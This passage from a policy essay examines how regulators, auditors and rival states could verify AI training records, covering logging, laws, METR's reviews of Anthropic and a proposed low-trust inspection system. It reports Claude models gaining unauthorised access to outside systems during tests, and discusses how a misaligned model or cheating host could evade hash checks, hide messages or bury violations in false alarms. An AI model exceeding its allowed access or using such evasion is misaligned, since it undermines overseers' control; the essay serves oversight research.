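Outside parties can draw even limited conclusions from a training record only if someone made it, kept it and handed it over. For most of the evidence described so far, only the developer can do that. Laws can punish a developer for refusing, and sensors can expose some false statements, but neither can recover a checkpoint that was never saved.

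| What the developer must do | Could a law require it? | Could measurement or a third party replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Log the run from the start | Yes, for future runs | Partly. Network taps and chip meters record traffic and compute, but not what the data mean |
| Keep checkpoints | Yes, for a set period | A third party could store encrypted copies |
| Make training repeatable | Yes, at some cost in speed | Attestation avoids the need for it |
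| Label what each job was for | Yes, with penalties for false labels | Partly. Sensors can tell some training from ordinary use, and cloud companies know who rented which chips |
| Explain the code and data | Yes, but an unhelpful answer is hard to punish | Hardly, though former staff may help |
| Give access to staff, files and models | Yes | Official inspectors could replace invited auditors |
| Declare every site and chip | Yes | Largely, for big sites |

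Developers have to set up logging and checkpoints before anyone knows there will be a dispute. A regulator that opens an investigation in June can order a developer to keep everything from then on, but it can't obtain a hash that the developer failed to send in March.

The developer's explanations are the hardest thing to replace. Suppose an auditor has all the code for a run and finds a filter that removed 3% of the documents for no obvious reason. The engineer who wrote it could explain it in ten minutes. Without that engineer, the auditor might spend weeks investigating and still only guess at the filter's purpose. A court can order a company to answer, but it can't easily make the company give a good answer.

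Records can also be incomplete when the developer is trying to help. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up gave it to them. Anthropic found the incidents by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that this search missed a further set of transcripts with internet access. An auditor who drew random samples from the July collection would have missed them too. Staff noticed the missing set in August, while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and found a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged,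 and found nothing else as serious.

### What the law compels

As of December 2026, the EU has the strongest legal powers over training records. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation on the training process, the origin and selection of the data, and the compute used. A developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative there, who keeps the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. The European Commission can demand these documents and any other information it needs to check compliance.

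If the documents aren't enough, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through the developer's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses or gives false or incomplete answers risks the fines described earlier. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June.

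These powers cover whatever training records exist, but the Act doesn't require a developer to save checkpoints, commit to its logs during training or make its runs repeatable. The Commission could receive a plausible description of a run and have little to test it against.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days. It doesn't give the state a general right to inspect training records. The law forbids materially false statements about how a developer is following its framework, so a developer that promised in its framework to keep verifiable records would take a legal risk by lying about them. A developer may redact the documents it publishes, but must keep the unredacted information for five years.

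New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). An incident report might lead investigators to a training run, but the duty to report doesn't create a record of that run.

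Illinois goes further with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). How much those audits reveal about training will depend on what the auditors may inspect and what the developers have promised. If a developer's framework contains no claim about how a model was trained, an auditor checking compliance with it may have little reason to open the training logs.

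California's legislature has also passed SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, which requires the state's Government Operations Agency to certify, by 1 January 2028, independent organisations that can test frontier models. The Assembly agreed to the final amendments on 30 August 2026, after which the governor could still veto the bill. Certification would help a reader judge who did the testing, but testers don't need a finished model's training record to test it.

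A small addition to these laws would make later investigations much easier. The laws could require developers to send a regulator a daily hash of their training logs, as suggested earlier, and to keep the logs for five years.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Some developers let outsiders see more than the law requires. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is a useful test of what this access achieves, because part of its safety argument concerns training. Anthropic argues that undetected severe, pervasive misalignment was very unlikely. It bases this on experience with earlier models, deliberately adversarial training experiments, its alignment tests, and the claim about its training processes quoted near the beginning.

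In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in October. They worked only from the internal version of the report, which included examples that the public version left out, so they had no logs, checkpoints or reward code to compare with Anthropic's account.

They thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The withheld examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

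On the training claim, Jurkovic and colleagues could judge whether the processes Anthropic described made hidden misalignment less likely, but they had to assume that the description was accurate and complete. With a verified record, they could, for example, have sampled the inputs to the reward code and checked them for the model's private reasoning. They still couldn't have ruled out misalignment from the record's accuracy alone, because a misaligned model can also have an accurate record.

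Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Because Anthropic chose not to use those rights, the public learned that the monitoring evidence was weaker than it looked.

METR had much closer access when it studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for over eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the real figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

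The public can't retrace most of that reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, along with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

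Hashes could make such redactions less of an obstacle. Anthropic could publish a Merkle root covering every file that METR examined. If the Commission later demanded the same files, it could confirm that it had received what METR saw. The public would still have to rely on others to review the files, but no longer only on a reviewer the company chose.

An outsider can find flaws in a developer's report by reading it closely, even without a full record. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February risk report had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", and that its evidence didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR agreed with the conclusion anyway, partly because of its own tests of the model. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but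 thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. For that review, METR had seen a private version of Anthropic's August report and extensive internal data.

### Access that the developer can withdraw

Access has widened quickly. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk with extra material that included five passages missing from the public version. By October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) described "employee-like access" for a METR team. Anthropic gave compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material it can't publish. A training record consists mainly of such information, so an evaluator with this access may see the record while the public sees only the evaluator's conclusions.

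EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team has company equipment and office space, but that Anthropic can still require some sensitive findings to be redacted.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had committed the company to this in September, and wanted evaluators to help assess training pipelines as well as finished models. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff for the job and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR also acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a research centre that hosts some of them. SE Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

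METR lacks the authority of a bank supervisor, whom a bank can't send away after an unwelcome finding. METR's willingness to criticise Anthropic's evidence suggests that it doesn't simply approve what it sees, but it could lose its access when that access mattered most. A law could fix this by letting the auditor stay until the audit is finished and report to the regulator without the company's permission.

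An auditor with no computing budget of its own would also depend on the developer for the computing needed to check a training run. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, but it used free tokens from the company. An earlier METR investigation, into an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, used about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI, according to Stan. The model that helped with the investigation came from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. Replaying parts of a large training run would cost even more than that investigation.

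Voluntary access also provides no evidence about companies that decline it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), but a developer with something to hide could have declined.

### A checking system for rival states

A state can't fine its rival or send police into its data centres. The low-trust system mentioned earlier, which rival states could fit to existing data centres, tries to reduce what each must take on trust. Its designer posted it on the forum LessWrong in 2026 and asked readers to find its faults. Each state would host equipment in its own data centres and inspect the other's in the same way:

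1. Network taps hash everything that enters or leaves a group of AI servers. The inspecting state receives only signed hashes, and the host state keeps the data.
2. The host lists which stretches of traffic belong to which jobs.
3. The inspecting state later picks some of the hashes at random and challenges the host to produce the data behind them.
4. The host loads those data into an evaluation environment, a small set of isolated computers inside its own data centre. The computers check the hashes, repeat the calculation and test the job against the agreed rules.
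5. The environment releases a short answer in a fixed format, such as a pass, or the hash of an offending file.

Nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The design therefore lets each state bring its own computers, made from different parts, and requires both sets to reach the same answer. Optical splitters give the host a copy of every signal the inspectors' devices send, so the host can make sure they aren't leaking secrets.

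Heavy calculations still need fast chips that a rival might have tampered with. A simple trusted device therefore sends the fast chip the inputs but not the result the host claimed. A corrupted chip can't copy a result it hasn't received, so it can match the host's result only by doing the calculation.

The designer wants states to be able to install the system within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1%. The host must still let the equipment in, store the data, make its calculations repeatable and allow people or cameras to guard the machines. It must also declare all its data centres, and the design relies on separate tracking of chips to detect any that it leaves out.

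### Deterrence and false alarms

The system doesn't have to catch every violation. It relies on the host being a covert adversary, a model that Aumann and Lindell set out in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*: the host cheats only if it expects to get away with it. Cheating doesn't pay if

p × C > G

where p is the chance of detection, C is what the state loses if it is caught, and G is what it gains by cheating. If getting caught costs ten times as much as the gain, any chance of detection above 10% is enough.

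Critics of the design replied that this works only if inspectors take an alarm to mean cheating. Chips fail, software has bugs, and an AI inspector may misread a harmless job. Suppose the gain from cheating is worth 10, the penalty for being caught is 100, and a violation sets off an alarm half the time. The expected penalty is 50, which is more than the gain. If false alarms become so common that inspectors resolve only one alarm in ten, the chance of exposure falls to 5% and the expected penalty to 5, which is less than the gain. A patient cheater could keep its violations within the usual rate of errors and wait for inspectors to get so used to false alarms that they ignore the real ones.

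The designer accepts that attribution is a problem, and proposes testing the system long enough to learn what its ordinary errors look like and agreeing in advance on a series of steps, each revealing more, that ends in a finding of either fault or malice. Nobody has yet written those steps. The critics' objection is strongest for rules that need judgement, such as a ban on certain kinds of research. It is weaker for a rule that a data centre may run only models on an approved list, because checking whether a model's hash is on the list takes little judgement.

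Deterrence also works only if the potential violator fears the penalty. A misaligned model working through permitted channels could produce traffic with correct hashes, and the threat of sanctions against its country might not deter it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, describes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The reference design mostly develops the two layers that use separate devices, because its designer doubts that rivals will soon trust each other's chips.

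If each of the six layers independently missed half of all violations, all six would miss only 1.6% of them. But some violations defeat several layers at once. A secret data centre has no inspected chips or monitoring devices, which leaves only the three layers that rely on people. Under the same assumptions, all three would miss it 12.5% of the time. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is fairly optimistic that states could verify many agreements without speculative new technology. Much of the equipment still has to be built and tested against serious attempts to defeat it.

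### Verifying training or allowing only inference

Researchers disagree about whether an agreement should try to verify training at all. The alternative is to block training on monitored chips and allow only inference, which means running finished models. Inspectors would then have no training record to check and would only need to confirm that the chips were running approved models and doing nothing else.

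*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues for measures to slow AI training. One is to wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, which would erase a newly trained checkpoint before anyone could finish copying it to other servers. Another is to recalculate the servers' outputs, so that less than 0.01% of their capacity is left for hidden messages. The post argues that any one of its measures would probably make training infeasible with current methods. It guesses that developers would need at least a year to find a way around them, unless AI greatly sped up their research.

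The limit on hidden messages has to be so low because reinforcement learning can work with small amounts of text. If a rack sends out 10 gigabytes of text a day and 0.01% of that is hidden messages, they could carry 1 megabyte a day, or roughly 250,000 tokens of a model's attempts at tasks. At that rate, sending a full update to a 70-billion-parameter model, at two bytes per weight, would take almost 400 years.

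Random checks also suit inference well, because it consists of a huge number of small, separate jobs. In an example given for the low-trust system, a fleet of 200,000 chips answers 17 billion requests a day. At published speeds for a 13-billion-parameter model, 100 chips could produce zero-knowledge proofs for about 11,000 of those answers. If all the proofs passed, the inspectors could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules, after checking only one in 1.6 million. This result covers only the requests that the host listed. The memory wipes are partly meant to help find work left off the list.

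The wipes are far from ready. In an initial test by Amodo, which builds verification tools, provably wiping one rack took about 24 hours and seems to have left more than 100 terabytes untouched. Supporters suggest keeping the slow storage drives outside the racks. The designer of the low-trust system estimates that wiping the remaining memory in a group of servers would then take tens of minutes, which is still too long for a wipe every few minutes.

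People who prefer verifying training to banning it object that a ban would also stop useful work. A developer that discovered a dangerous fault in a released model couldn't retrain the model, and much alignment research involves training models. A ban would also require a far larger political concession from the states than a record would, since they would have to give up training on the monitored chips rather than account for it.

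The two approaches might be used one after the other. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests that installing the measures could take a year, so blocking training for another year would give governments two years to develop better verification. However, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expected a deployable proof of concept for verified pretraining only around mid-2029, and it would not cover reinforcement learning. If an agreement began in early 2027, its two years would end in early 2029, before the proof of concept was expected.

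The designer of the low-trust system would also begin with inference, and would rely on audits of finished models until training verification was ready. A critic replied that the evidence is most ambiguous in those audits. Another commenter would start with a cruder method, using software to sort jobs into "training", "inference" and "potentially training" from data that cloud companies already collect on how their chips are working. The last label would prove nothing, but inspectors could use it to decide where to look. States could begin this almost at once, so it seems a sensible first step whichever side is right about the rest.

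### Evidence that needs no permission

Outsiders can gather some evidence even if a developer or a state refuses to help. They can tell little from it about what a model learned. The evidence is most useful for finding chips that the developer left out of its account.

Sales records show roughly how many advanced chips a buyer received. If a company bought 100,000 H100s and its declared sites hold 90,000, the missing 10,000 could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days at 40% utilisation. The gap may have an innocent explanation, such as resale or breakage. A company can also obtain chips that aren't recorded as its purchases by using intermediaries, smuggling them, or renting them from another buyer. If a state makes its own chips, its rivals may have no sales records to consult.

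Satellite images can show new buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, and images taken over several months show when a site grew. They work best for the largest runs. If each H100 needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including the rest of the server and the cooling, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP over 90 days would take about 325,000 chips and nearly 500 megawatts. That is as much as a fair-sized power station produces, and it would be very hard to hide. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP in the same time would take about 3,300 chips and 5 megawatts, and could fit inside an ordinary industrial building where satellite images would not reveal it.

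Electricity use is also evidence of when the machines were busy. A grid operator could notice that a supposedly idle site had drawn 25 megawatts for two months, about what Meta's 16,384 chips would need under the same assumption. The meter readings wouldn't show whether the chips were used to train a model or to answer customers' questions. A sensor on an individual chip can sometimes distinguish the two, as in the supply-current experiment described earlier, but inspectors need permission to attach it. If a site generates its own power, there is no grid operator to ask, though heat and fuel deliveries may still show that it is running.

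Whistleblowers can supply information that sensors can't. An engineer may know that a run is missing from the log, that a project has a misleading label, or that a filter existed to hide something. A secret is harder to keep when more people know it. As an invented example, if each person who knew about a hidden run had a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be 64% with 50 people and 10% with five. This calculation assumes that colleagues decide independently, which they don't really do. As AI takes over more of the work of training models, fewer people may need to know about a hidden run.

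Legal protection for whistleblowers is patchy. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may not cover an engineer who prepares training data. The protected reports concern catastrophic risks and violations of the Act, and leaving a run out of a voluntary training record might be neither. In a country that treats such a report as espionage, a whistleblower would risk severe punishment as well as losing their job.

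A whistleblower may also be mistaken, or may have seen only part of a project. Commitments made during training can help a regulator check the whistleblower's evidence. If an engineer hands over a log and its hash matches one that the developer sent to the regulator months earlier, the developer can't dismiss the log as a forgery. If the engineer hands over a file that matches no commitment, it might be fake, or it might come from a run that the developer left out of its commitments. The regulator would then know which machines and dates to ask about.
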